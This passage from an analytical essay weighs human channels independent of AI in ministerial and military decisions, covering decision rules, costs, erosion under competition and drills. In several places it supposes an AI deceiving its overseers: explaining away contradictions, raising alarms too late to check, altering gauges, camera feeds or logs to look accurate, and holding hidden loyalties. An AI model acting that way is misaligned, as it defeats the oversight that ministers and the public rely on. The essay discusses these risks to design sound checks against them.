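| AI alone | 10 / 40 | 10 / 40 |
| Officer can veto | 48 / 8 | 29 / 24 |
| Officer must concur | 48 / 8 | 124 / 4 |
| Disagreement triggers review | 7 / 26 | 8 / 33 |
| Either is enough | 2 / 192 | 6 / 116 |

Review does well in the table because it can also catch a mobilisation that the AI missed. But reviewers would have to settle 230 disagreements if the officer always answered, and they may run out of time, so the ministry needs a default for unfinished reviews. If the AI's answer is "yes" and the officer's is "no", doing nothing by default gives the officer a veto in practice, while acting by default means the ministry follows the AI.

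Each rule also gives an enemy a different target. If the officer must concur before the ministry can act, an enemy can paralyse it by cutting the officer's telephone line. If the officer only has a veto, the enemy has to deceive or bribe him into using it.

### Launching an attack and responding to one

The choice between these rules depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the officer answers half the time, requiring his agreement instead of giving him a veto prevents 20 false alarms but adds 95 missed mobilisations. This is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least 4.75 times as harmful as a miss. A false alarm might well be that harmful if it leads a government to bomb a neighbour that was only holding an exercise. A government considering a first strike can also usually wait for the officer to answer, so it should require agreement.

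The opposite rule suits protective steps, such as cancelling leave and moving aircraft out of range. Acting on a "yes" from either the AI or the independent channel prevents four more misses than relying on the AI alone, but causes 76 more false alarms. That makes sense if a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. SAC's original instruction followed this logic, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and crews could shut down their engines again. But protective steps can look like preparations for war to the other side, so they aren't always low-risk.

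The US military makes a similar distinction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning. The instruction accepts more false reports in return for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at forces abroad, but requires warning of an attack on the United States to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real information is often so clear, and he worries that a false regional alarm could spread because the regional and homeland warning systems share satellites.

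Retaliation is harder to classify because it is a response but can't be undone. Wright argues that the president can wait, because even if an attack destroyed all 450 land-based missiles the United States then had, about 1,050 warheads on submarines would survive. Defenders of a quick launch reply that the president should have every option available. Wright's argument seems stronger for a country with forces that can survive a first strike, since a country without them has much less time to wait for a second channel.

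### When the AI can explain the contradiction

Contradictions are hardest to act on when the AI can explain them. Suppose it reports a mobilisation, but the officer's freight dispatcher has seen no tanks. The AI replies that the army is moving them at night on another line, and that the dispatcher only works days. This may be true. But an AI that was mistaken or dishonest about the mobilisation could produce an equally good explanation, and AI models have already out-argued elite debaters.

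If the AI would give a convincing explanation whether or not the army was mobilising, the explanation isn't evidence. The probability should stay at 0.54, the estimate based on the AI's "yes" and the officer's "no". The explanation becomes useful only when it predicts something people can check and would not otherwise expect.

If tanks are using the other line, for example, a signalman there should have heard heavy trains at night. Suppose he would report them with probability 0.7 if the army were mobilising and 0.1 if it weren't. If he reported them, the probability of mobilisation would rise to 0.89, and if he didn't, it would fall to 0.28. A vague prediction is much less useful. If freight trains often use the line at night, he might report heavy trains with probability 0.6 even if the army weren't mobilising, and his report would raise the probability of mobilisation only to 0.58.

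People should choose the test and write down which result would count against the AI before anyone looks. If the AI chose the test, it could pick one whose result it already knew, or one that relied on a camera feed it could alter. If the AI's prediction fails and it then suggests that the tanks went by lorry, that explanation must pass its own test. Otherwise the AI can explain away any evidence, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection.

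NORAD officers could run such a test in 1979. The obvious explanation for why the sensors had detected nothing was that they had broken, in which case there would have been faults in the satellites or their data links. Brown reported that both were working normally. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that officers reviewed the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites within minutes.

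Sometimes there isn't time to test an explanation for the contradiction. In 1983, one good explanation for the empty radar screens was that the missiles might still be below the horizon, and the radars would have tested it in about 15 minutes. But a missile from a submarine near the coast may land before any test is possible. After the October 1979 alarm, Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

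The ministry should disregard any explanation from the AI that it hasn't tested. It can still take protective steps, but not attack. This also prevents a misaligned AI from triggering an attack just by raising the alarm too late for anyone to check. However, the minister will sometimes hold back even though an honest AI has explained the contradiction correctly, perhaps with terrible results. The ministry can make this less likely by listing the explanations it expects, such as jamming, night movements or a source who has changed sides, and arranging a quick test for each before a crisis begins.

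## What the channels cost

An independent channel costs money to run. It can also delay a decision, and its false alarms can stop a minister from acting on a correct report. If people do work that an AI does better, the ministry also loses some accuracy or speed. It makes sense to estimate these four drawbacks separately, because a channel can do well on one and badly on another. Checking paper records costs little but takes days. A call from the border takes minutes, but only if the ministry has already paid for an officer to spend years there.

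### Running costs

Election audits provide some of the clearest cost figures. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four pilot audits from 2008, which cost an average of $0.44 per audited ballot. In one small contest in Marin County, officials counted 4,336 ballots, about three-quarters of the total. In another contest, with nearly 20 times as many ballots but a wider margin, they counted only 3,347.

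Singer and McBurnett (2018), in *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit*, report that the audit cost under $4,000 in an election with more than half a million voters, or less than a cent per voter. The county reduced the work by accepting a risk limit of 20% and by setting a limit only for the three contests with the widest margins. A limit of 5% would have required checking nearly twice as many ballots.

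Most of the work can come before anyone checks anything. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* estimates from a model that listing how many ballots are in each batch takes 95–99% of the audit time in large states with moderate margins. Orange County avoided much of this work by weighing each batch on a precision scale, which took almost no extra time. The fuel ledgers would also take much longer to keep than to check. If reading the tanks takes three hours a week at each of the 200 depots, the workers will spend 31,200 hours a year on the ledgers, while the aide's monthly checks will take about 600.

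International inspectors are much more expensive. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) assigns safeguards about €172 million of a proposed €439 million budget for 2026, counting each dollar as one euro. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024. That is very roughly €12,000 a day, or €57,000 per activity. An extra visit would cost less, because the safeguards budget also pays for work away from the sites. Money is tight, however, as IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows for no growth before inflation, while the EU expects the Agency will probably need more money to meet its legal obligations.

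Local checks can be much cheaper. Auditors in Gujarat's reformed system received 45,000 rupees per plant, or about $900. At Pew's rate of $11 per respondent, a survey with 1,600 respondents would cost $17,600 before postage and staff.

### Delay and false alarms

Waiting does no harm if it doesn't delay the decision. Orange County finished its audit before it had to certify the election, so the audit didn't hold up the result. In the mobilisation example, waiting becomes dangerous only after the minister's 24 hours run out, because the brigade might then arrive after the attack.

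Advocates of faster intelligence worry about delay. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that computers can now process satellite data and intercepted signals in minutes instead of hours, but agencies still pass the results through several offices. Each handoff adds control and delay. Another article there cites Sherman Kent, who helped found modern American intelligence analysis, for the view that an assessment that arrives too late is useless.

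A ministry can avoid some of the delay by starting the human analysis at the same time as the AI's. If the AI takes an hour and the team takes two days, the minister still waits almost two days after the AI's answer for the team's, but he can use that time to make reversible preparations.

False alarms can easily cost more than the check itself. Hall and colleagues note that people and scanners will almost inevitably disagree about a few hand-marked ballots. If a single disagreement triggered a full count, officials in the larger Marin contest would have had to count all 121,295 ballots at $0.44 each, which would have cost about $53,000, compared with $1,500 for the sample. Risk-limiting audits therefore tolerate small disagreements, and the ministry's 5% threshold for the fuel tanks serves the same purpose.

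When a false alarm stops an action, the main loss is whatever the action would have achieved. False alarms also do slower harm, because a minister who has needlessly held back three times will probably take the fourth warning less seriously.

### What the army saved with Maven

The best-known estimate of what people give up by working without AI comes from the US Army. The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, uses AI to mark possible targets, and helps officers choose a weapon and order a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people and that many consider the most efficient in US military history.

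This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Corps was taking part in exercises, while the earlier cell was fighting a war. Probasco doesn't define "performance" or say how often either cell chose a wrong target. She relied partly on anonymous interviews and left out details of the system because the military still uses it. Computers and communications also improved in many other ways between the Iraq war and the exercises.

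CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the staffing figures and adds that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That was ten times as many as had been possible before Maven, but the count does not measure accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, though the technology has improved since. One officer described approving its suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If this is common, some of the time Maven saves comes from people checking less.

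It also matters which part of the work became faster. Drew Cukor, who founded the project, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are presumably a rough guess, but if software did all of the gathering and none of the analysis, 60 people could do the work of 2,000. A ministry could therefore keep human judgement and save most of the labour, even if somebody still drew some documents directly from the original sources.

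People cannot match AI's coverage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures the company collects in a single day. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, while reviewing a random sample of one picture in a thousand would take about 31.

It is less clear that people give up accuracy on the few cases that matter most. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) criticises American imagery analysis for failing to modernise its systems, but grants that human analysts continued to succeed in the most consequential cases, including identifying Osama bin Laden's compound. But successes like this are easy to remember, and they don't show how many other compounds the analysts missed.

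### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a channel costs $20 million a year and guards one decision a year, on which an AI error would lose $10 billion. The channel catches 40% of the AI's errors. When the AI is right, it raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and each false alarm costs $50 million. The channel pays for itself if the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds

$$p = \frac{C + D + fF}{cL + fF}$$

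where *C* is the running cost, *D* is the cost of delay, *f* is the false-alarm rate, *F* is the cost of each false alarm, *c* is the catch rate and *L* is the loss from an error. If there is no delay, this gives

$$p = \frac{20 + 0.05 \times 50}{0.4 \times 10{,}000 + 0.05 \times 50} \approx 0.56\%$$

or about one decision in 178. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, the channel would save about $80 million a year on average and cost about $22 million.

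| Share of AI errors caught | Break-even with no cost of delay | Break-even if delay costs $10 million | Break-even if delay costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 0.56% | 0.81% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 0.28% | 0.41% | 1.5% |

Delay can easily matter more than the budget. If waiting loses the minister $100 million, speeding up the channel is much more important than trimming its $20 million budget. The size of the possible loss matters just as much. If an error would lose only $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to 5.6%.

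The catch rate should count only errors that the channel prevents. Before October 2023, Israel's analysts gave warnings that their superiors didn't act on. If a minister ignores half of his channel's warnings, whether they are right or wrong, its effective catch rate falls from 40% to 20%. The break-even probability then nearly doubles, to 1.1%, although the ministry pays the same staff.

An organisation can estimate most of these inputs. It knows what it pays its staff, and it can plant false reports to see how many the channel catches, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Nobody can yet estimate how often an AI will be seriously wrong on this kind of decision. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.56%, the ministry would need 532 such decisions in a row without a serious error. At one decision a year, that would take more than five centuries, and the ministry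 would replace the AI many times in that period.

The calculation is still useful, because the minister only has to judge whether the error rate is above or below the break-even point. The AI in the mobilisation example is wrong 5% of the time, nearly nine times the break-even rate. Many of its errors wouldn't cost $10 billion, so the real comparison is closer. But an opponent of the channel would have to argue that the AI makes a catastrophic mistake on fewer than one such decision in 178, and there is little evidence for such a precise claim.

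The formula also leaves out the value of having people who can carry on without the AI. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. According to CSIS, Claude had until then been the only large language model in Maven. A senior official said connecting other models to the classified systems would take a lot of work.

### The case for AI-native analysis

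Some people who build intelligence programmes would object that this calculation makes the wrong comparison. They argue in The Cipher Brief that agencies should redesign analysis around AI instead of using it to speed up the old process. On this view, a ministry that spends money on the old methods will make worse decisions.

An analyst considers several explanations, decides how far to trust each source and weighs the sources against each other, but the finished report leaves most of this out. With AI tools, she could record these judgements as structured data while she works. The system could then update its estimates whenever new information arrived, and a minister could ask for the latest estimate at any time. If an estimate turned out to be wrong, analysts could trace the mistake to a particular source or weighting.

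The records would also make accuracy measurable. One common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives mobilisation a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The design lets an agency find out how accurate its analysts are and learn from their errors, but its proponents acknowledge that it doesn't automatically make analysts more accurate.

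Much of this is persuasive. A human channel that nobody has ever scored may well be worse than its owners think, and Curveball's handlers would have benefited from a clear record of what depended on his word. But forecasting tournaments have scored people for years, and a ministry can score probabilities that its analysts wrote on paper, so accuracy is not becoming measurable "for the first time in history". AI makes such scoring practical for thousands of judgements instead of a few dozen.

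But the scores are reliable only if the record of what happened is accurate. If an AI predicts that the fuel reserves will last 40 days and also reads the gauges used to check that prediction, it could score perfectly while the tanks are empty. The scheme also requires that nobody revises a judgement afterwards, which is hard to guarantee if the AI can edit the log. An AI-native agency would therefore benefit from a measuring rod for checking the tanks and a write-once disc for storing the judgements. Tracing a conclusion back through the system also doesn't reveal a document that never entered it.

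The objection is strongest against a ministry that would replace its AI with people. In the forecasting example, replacing the AI would make the ministry's typical error 50% larger, whereas adding the human team to the AI made the error slightly smaller.

The $20 million could also go towards a better AI. If the current AI is wrong 1% of the time, the better one would have to prevent about 38% of those errors to do as much good as the channel. That may be achievable for honest mistakes, because AI systems are improving quickly. Improving the AI is less promising against tampering or hidden aims, which could be harder to notice in a more capable AI.

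### Paying for a small check

Keeping a small check beside the AI takes far fewer people than returning to the old way of working. If an army that had cut its targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 hired another 20 to work without the AI, it would give up only about 1% of its staff savings. At the old rate of work, the new hires could re-examine one target in a hundred. If the AI proposed 1,000 targets a day and 5% were wrong, ten random checks a day would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error within a week. Finding one would show the army that the system was unreliable, but the checks wouldn't save most of the people at the wrongly chosen targets.

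Money is unlikely to be the obstacle at this scale. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, according to CSIS, so a check costing $20 million would add less than 1% to that amount.

Rotation lowers the cost further. Suppose a ministry relies on AI for ten standing questions, such as how much fuel it has or whether a neighbour is mobilising. A team could check two each month instead of all ten, which would cost about a fifth as much and cover every question in five months. But if the order is fixed, a dishonest official can work out when a question won't be checked. Drawing a new order by lot for each round makes this harder, though it can leave up to nine months between checks on the same question. The ministry could also pick two questions at random each month. A fault that lasted all year would then have a 7% chance of going unchecked.

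Rotation works much less well against a false report that appears only once, which would have an 80% chance of being missed that month. The team should therefore interrupt its routine whenever the minister faces a decision like the $10 billion one, and check all the evidence for it. If the same $20 million team could do this for five such decisions a year, the running cost would fall to $4 million per decision, and the break-even probability to 0.16%. The routine checks would also keep the team in practice and show how often it raises false alarms.

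## How the channels erode under competition

A ministry can afford a small human check alongside its AI, but it may not keep one for long. Such a channel usually erodes without anyone deciding to abolish it. For years it changes no decision, so its budget shrinks. The remaining staff start using AI to get through their work and lose the skill of doing it alone. Eventually the channel is still on the organisation chart but provides little independent evidence. There seems to be no published case of an AI-independent channel going through this whole sequence, but other fields offer evidence for the separate steps, much of it from before modern AI.

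### Years without a catch

If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the $20 million channel in the break-even example would catch an error about once every 125 years and raise a false alarm about once every 20 years. Over a decade, it has a 92% chance of catching nothing and a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The channel still more than repays its cost on average, but an official looking for cuts will probably see ten years of spending, no errors caught, and perhaps an embarrassing false alarm.

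The US government closed a navigation backup in a similar situation. Loran-C was a network of ground stations whose radio signals let ships and aircraft find their position. Its signals were far stronger than GPS signals, and so harder to jam, but by the 2000s most users had switched to GPS. In 2008, the Department of Homeland Security announced that an upgraded version would become the national backup for GPS. The next administration called Loran-C obsolete and expected to save about $190 million over five years by closing it. The Coast Guard switched off the American signals in February 2010.

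Loran-C's low use in normal years was a poor measure of its value, because people need a backup mainly when the main system fails. Setting up a new backup proved slower than closing the old network, which had taken about a year. In December 2018, Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, provided that Congress supplied the money. The department tested technologies from 11 companies, but the deadline passed without a national system.

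### Cuts that barely move the headline figure

The data collection behind official statistics is easy to cut because the headline number still appears every month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures inflation from about 100,000 prices and 8,000 rents a month, which its staff collect mostly in person or by telephone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). In 2025, it stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo, and suspended about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) says the bureau made these cuts to match the work to its resources. Fortune (2025) reports that the bureau blamed a staffing shortage in an email to economists. Its budget had fallen by 19% after inflation since 2009, according to Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025),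 and a federal hiring freeze kept it from replacing people who left. The government had also closed two panels of outside experts who advised on economic statistics.

To estimate the effect of the cuts, the bureau removed the three cities from its past data. Annual inflation changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. The published figure, rounded to one decimal place, stayed the same in 52 of 77 months and moved by 0.1 points in the other 25. An official could fairly conclude that the three cities weren't worth their cost, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average, and the simulation left out the 15% cut elsewhere and the figures for particular regions and products.

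A series of small cuts can also do damage that isn't apparent from any one of them. Removing 15% of a simple random sample raises its typical error by only about 8%, but five successive cuts, each removing 15% of what remains, raise it by 50%.

Lost observations are also hard to replace, because nobody can collect last month's prices afterward. During the 2025 government shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no consumer prices from 1 October to 12 November. BLS notes that the missing October data still affected its rent indexes the following April.

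The UK's Labour Force Survey declined mainly because people stopped answering it. Its response rate fell from around 50% to around 15% in ten years, according to a Financial Times figure in SPICe Spotlight's *How is Scotland's labour market performing?* (2023). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then worsened the problem by ending a pandemic-era boost to the sample in July 2023, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* notes. That October, the ONS suspended publications based on the survey for about four months, and they later lost their status as accredited official statistics. Personnel Today quotes a warning that delays in fixing the survey would leave some Treasury and Bank of England decisions "misinformed at worst".

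The ONS has since repaired much of the damage by spending more on payments to respondents, on interviewers and on a larger sample. By early 2026, it had data on about 80,000 people a quarter, compared with 44,000 at the low point and 84,000 in late 2019. But it reported a response rate in Great Britain of only 25.1%, while the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A* gives 36.2% for early 2020. The survey recovered partly because the ONS approached more households, which doesn't correct the bias if people who refuse differ from people who answer. Some improvements also took at least 15 months to show up fully, because the ONS interviews each household five times over a year.

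Neither statistics office was losing users to a competitor. A channel can therefore erode through ordinary budget pressure and public indifference, so even a ministry with no rivals has to protect its own channels.

### When machines fill the gaps

A shortage of staff may not show in the amount of data a channel produces. In May 2026, the ONS assigned too few telephone interviewers to the Labour Force Survey while running it in parallel with a planned replacement (ONS, *Learning from an operational issue temporarily impacting LFS data*, 2026). Responses fell by 14%, according to Euronext. The dataset for March to May still contained about 80,000 people, because the ONS carries forward a household's previous answers when it gets no new ones.

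Headline employment and unemployment figures hardly changed, though the effect on working hours was slightly larger. The ONS concedes that it should have noticed the mistake earlier, but it could at least estimate the effect afterwards because it knew which answers it had carried forward. A ministry couldn't make such an estimate if an overworked officer had asked a language model to turn three thin conversations into five full reports.

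People who write for a living also have a reason to use AI, which lets them produce more. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of the online workers in a small study used a language model to summarise medical abstracts, a task meant for humans. In a ministry, an officer who writes three reports a week without AI may look lazy beside a colleague who files ten with it. AI companies face the same pressure, and use their own models to evaluate new ones because people can't read everything the new models write.

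### Skills that fade

This erosion is harder to accept because staff may be unable to go back to working without AI when they have to. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it in some examinations but not in others.

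Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

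This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The result held after adjustment for the measured differences between the two groups of patients, but the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way.

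A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but after they lost it their results did not differ significantly from before. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

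Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. The loss may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital more than a ministry whose analysts use AI on most days, because the analysts won't have months to recover in a crisis.

### Checks that survive on paper

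A human fallback is a plan for people to take over when an automated system fails or can no longer be trusted. It is nominal if staff are supposed to switch to manual work but nobody has tried it. For the fallback to be real, staff need to know when to switch and who may order it, and they need to have recently done the work without the AI under realistic conditions. A ministry could ask whether its staff could answer its ten standing questions for the next 72 hours with every AI system switched off. If nobody knows, the fallback is probably nominal.

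A check can also become nominal because the original record no longer exists. In 2019, the White House budget office and the National Archives told US federal agencies to move to electronic records. Since the end of June 2024, the Archives has accepted new transfers of permanent records only in electronic form, with limited exceptions. Agencies that scan paper to the required standard can generally destroy the originals. Electronic records save storage space and are much easier to search. Write-once copies under separate control would preserve most of the independence of paper. Without them, a clerk who compares a file with "the original" may be comparing two copies of the same altered scan.

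The approval of Boeing's 737 MAX is a more serious case of a check that kept its legal form. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus model. As with other airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left part of the certification to the manufacturer's own employees. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push its nose down. According to testimony in Aviation Week's *FAA Had 737 MCAS Oversight; Delegated It To Boeing*, the FAA at first kept the review of MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing once it was confident of the company's expertise. Investigators later found that MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

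An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangements also didn't ensure that its employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough. Yet both organisations had followed the established certification process, so anyone who asked beforehand whether the regulator was checking the aircraft would truthfully have been told that it was.

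The MAX case shows how competition can make a weak check hard to strengthen. It isn't evidence of a sudden decline, since American regulators have delegated work since the 1920s. FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* defends delegation partly because Europe does something similar, so delegating helps the United States keep "a level playing field with foreign competitors". This is reasonable, but European regulators could cite the FAA to defend their own delegation in the same way.

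### Two banks and a human check

A simple game shows how two rivals can both drop a channel that both would like to keep. Suppose that two banks use AI to approve large loans, and each also has a human team that checks the borrowers independently. Each bank earns $10 million a year before the following effects:

- A team costs its bank $2 million a year, including the cost of delay.
- A bank without a team answers borrowers faster, which takes $3 million of profit from a rival that still has one.
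- Without a team, AI errors that the team would have caught cost the bank $4 million a year on average.

The table gives each bank's profit in millions of dollars, with Bank A's first.

| | Bank B keeps its team | Bank B drops its team |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps its team | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Bank A drops its team | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Bank B keeps its team, Bank A earns 9 by dropping its own and 8 by keeping it. If Bank B drops its team, Bank A earns 6 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. Bank A therefore does better by dropping its team whatever Bank B does, and the same is true of Bank B. Both banks drop their teams and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had kept them.

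Let *k* be the cost of the team, *s* the profit that moves to the faster bank, and *L* the average loss from errors that a team would have caught. The banks are in this trap when

$$k < L < k + s$$

which here means a loss between 2 and 5. If *L* is below 2, the team isn't worth its cost to either bank, and both are right to drop it. If *L* is above 5, each bank keeps its team even if the other doesn't.

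The result changes if something shifts these numbers:

- A shared rule can fine a bank that has no working team. The fine has to cost it more than 1 on average, so if the regulator catches only a quarter of offenders, each fine must exceed 4.
- If failures are visible, a bank also loses customers after each error. An extra loss of 2 a year would raise *L* to 6, and both banks would keep their teams.
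- Customers who demand a human check make speed less profitable. If only 1 instead of 3 moved to the faster bank, it would pay each bank to keep its team whatever the other did.

A promise can also work if the banks compete for many years and can see each other's teams. A bank that breaks the promise by dropping its team gains 1 in the first year, but loses 2 in every later year once its rival does the same. But a nominal team looks much like a real one from outside, and a manager who plans to leave next year has little reason to care about the later losses.

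Real banks would find the choice less clear than this. They don't know *L*, and managers who have gone ten years without a serious error may estimate it at 1 when it is really 6. A bank can also shrink its team by a tenth each year, so that no single cut clearly breaks a promise. And *L* includes only the bank's own losses. Boeing paid heavily for the MAX, but the passengers' deaths were a far greater loss than anything in its accounts, so a company may drop a check that the public would want it to keep, even without pressure from rivals.

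The trap is probably wider for armies than for banks. Between governments, *s* might be an advantage in a war, and no regulator above them can impose a fine. An army that has seen a rival do the work of 2,000 people with 20 will find it hard to keep a slower process.

### Rules, money and drills

A legal minimum can stop rivals from undercutting each other, but only if it requires something harder to fake than "human oversight". The law required FAA approval for the 737 MAX, yet the plane entered service with flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes. A better rule would require a result, such as people showing each year that they can estimate the fuel reserves to within 5% in three days without AI. It would also need funding. Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring a backup for GPS but did not fund its construction.

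Governments can also legally require the public to answer surveys, as Australia does. The head of the UK's statistics service suggested that compulsory participation might help with some surveys and called it "a fine balance", according to Personnel Today. It would raise the response rate, but people who answer only because they must may answer carelessly or hand the questions to a chatbot.

Protected budgets keep the channel funded through the long quiet periods. The ministry could fund its channel for five or ten years at a time through a body that doesn't also pay for the AI, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. Guaranteed money could keep a useless channel running, so the body should see the channel's scores and be able to replace its staff without cutting its budget.

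A surprise drill is the most direct way to find out whether a fallback works. On a random day, so that staff can't prepare answers with AI beforehand, an official switches off the AI and asks them for something that can be checked, such as the amount of fuel at ten depots. She records how long they take, how far off they are, and which of them have never done the work by hand. Drills interrupt normal work, so the first few should cover one depot instead of ten.

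Drills measure skill better than they preserve it. The Polish doctors kept doing unassisted examinations, and their results still seem to have got worse, so occasional practice may not be enough. Keeping a few analysts off AI for months at a time is probably safer. Small drills can also miss gradual decline. With 50 examinations, chance alone would typically move a detection rate by about six percentage points, as much as the drop in Poland. The ministry would have to combine the results of many drills to detect a change that small.

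The FAA has tried something like a long drill. In 2019, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing alternated weeks doing the checks for the MAX and the 787, and the agency found their results comparable, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The FAA then let Boeing issue the certificates again. Alternating costs little and keeps the regulator's own people in practice. But Boeing presumably knew the agency was comparing results, and checking whether a finished aircraft is fit to fly is very different from judging new software such as MCAS. A separate reform may help more with new designs. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to report interference with the employees who act for the regulator, and the FAA lets those employees speak to its officials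 directly at any time.

Publishing what a channel catches would help make its value visible. Real catches are too rare to be enough, but inspectors can also plant errors. If they slip 100 false reports into the AI's output each year and the channel catches 40, the finance ministry has a catch rate to review every year. The inspectors should publish the channel's false alarms too. An intelligence agency can't publish the details, but it could report the totals to a parliamentary committee.

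Agreements between rivals are the hardest remedy to sustain, because each side has to know that the other's channel is real. The two banks could let an inspector they both trust watch unannounced drills at each bank. They would need their regulator's approval, since an agreement between competitors to keep a costly step can look like a cartel. Hostile governments are very unlikely to let foreigners watch their analysts at work. A government might still keep its channel whatever its rival did, if a false alarm could start a war it doesn't want.

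### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy has shown that an organisation can revive a skill it has dropped. Around 2006 it stopped training its officers in celestial navigation (working out a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon) because GPS was easier and far more accurate. It later began to worry about attacks on satellites and computers, and in 2015 the Naval Academy started teaching the subject again.

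The Navy could do this fairly easily because others had kept up the skill. International rules still required merchant ship officers to learn it, and the US Naval Observatory still published tables of predicted star positions. A ministry that wants to be able to revive human analysis later should therefore make sure that someone, perhaps a university or a retired officers' association, keeps practising it.

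The revival also began with only a few hours of lessons for midshipmen, enough to learn the theory but probably not to fix a position reliably from a rolling deck. To find out whether a crew could manage without GPS, the Navy would have to switch off the receivers on a ship at sea, let the officers navigate for several days, and measure how far the ship was from where they thought it was.

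## Which decisions need these channels most

Few organisations can keep more than a handful of channels in working order, with practised staff and surprise drills, so they have to choose which decisions get one. Choosing by the size of the stakes alone would direct most of the money to a few decisions that a human check can barely help with.

### Seven things to ask about a decision

The size of the possible loss still matters a great deal, because a larger loss can justify a channel even when errors are rarer. Irreversibility limits how much of that loss an organisation can avoid once it discovers the mistake. A central bank that raises interest rates because of a false inflation figure can lower them again a few weeks later, but a government that bombs a neighbour because of a false report can't undo the damage.

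If someone has a motive to deceive, the AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether its current report is true, because a deceiver can save the false report for the case that matters.

Decisions need these channels more when the results can't show users that an AI is failing. Users of an AI that forecasts the next day's electricity demand can check it against actual demand every day, and they would notice a serious fault within a week. But after a country starts a preventive war, nobody can find out whether the other country would have attacked.

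A decision may badly need a channel that can't be built. Nobody can observe what inflation will be in two years the way they can look into a fuel tank. Sometimes it helps to ask about something visible instead, as with the brigades near the border. If people can't observe the decisive fact before the decision is due, the organisation may do better to spend its money on making the decision less urgent.

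It also matters whether the AI system or its supplier has a stake in the answer. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns about models trained to favour a particular actor whenever an opportunity arises. Such a model might overlook intelligence that incriminates that actor. Many government offices use the same few models, so a slight bias in one model could affect all of them at once.

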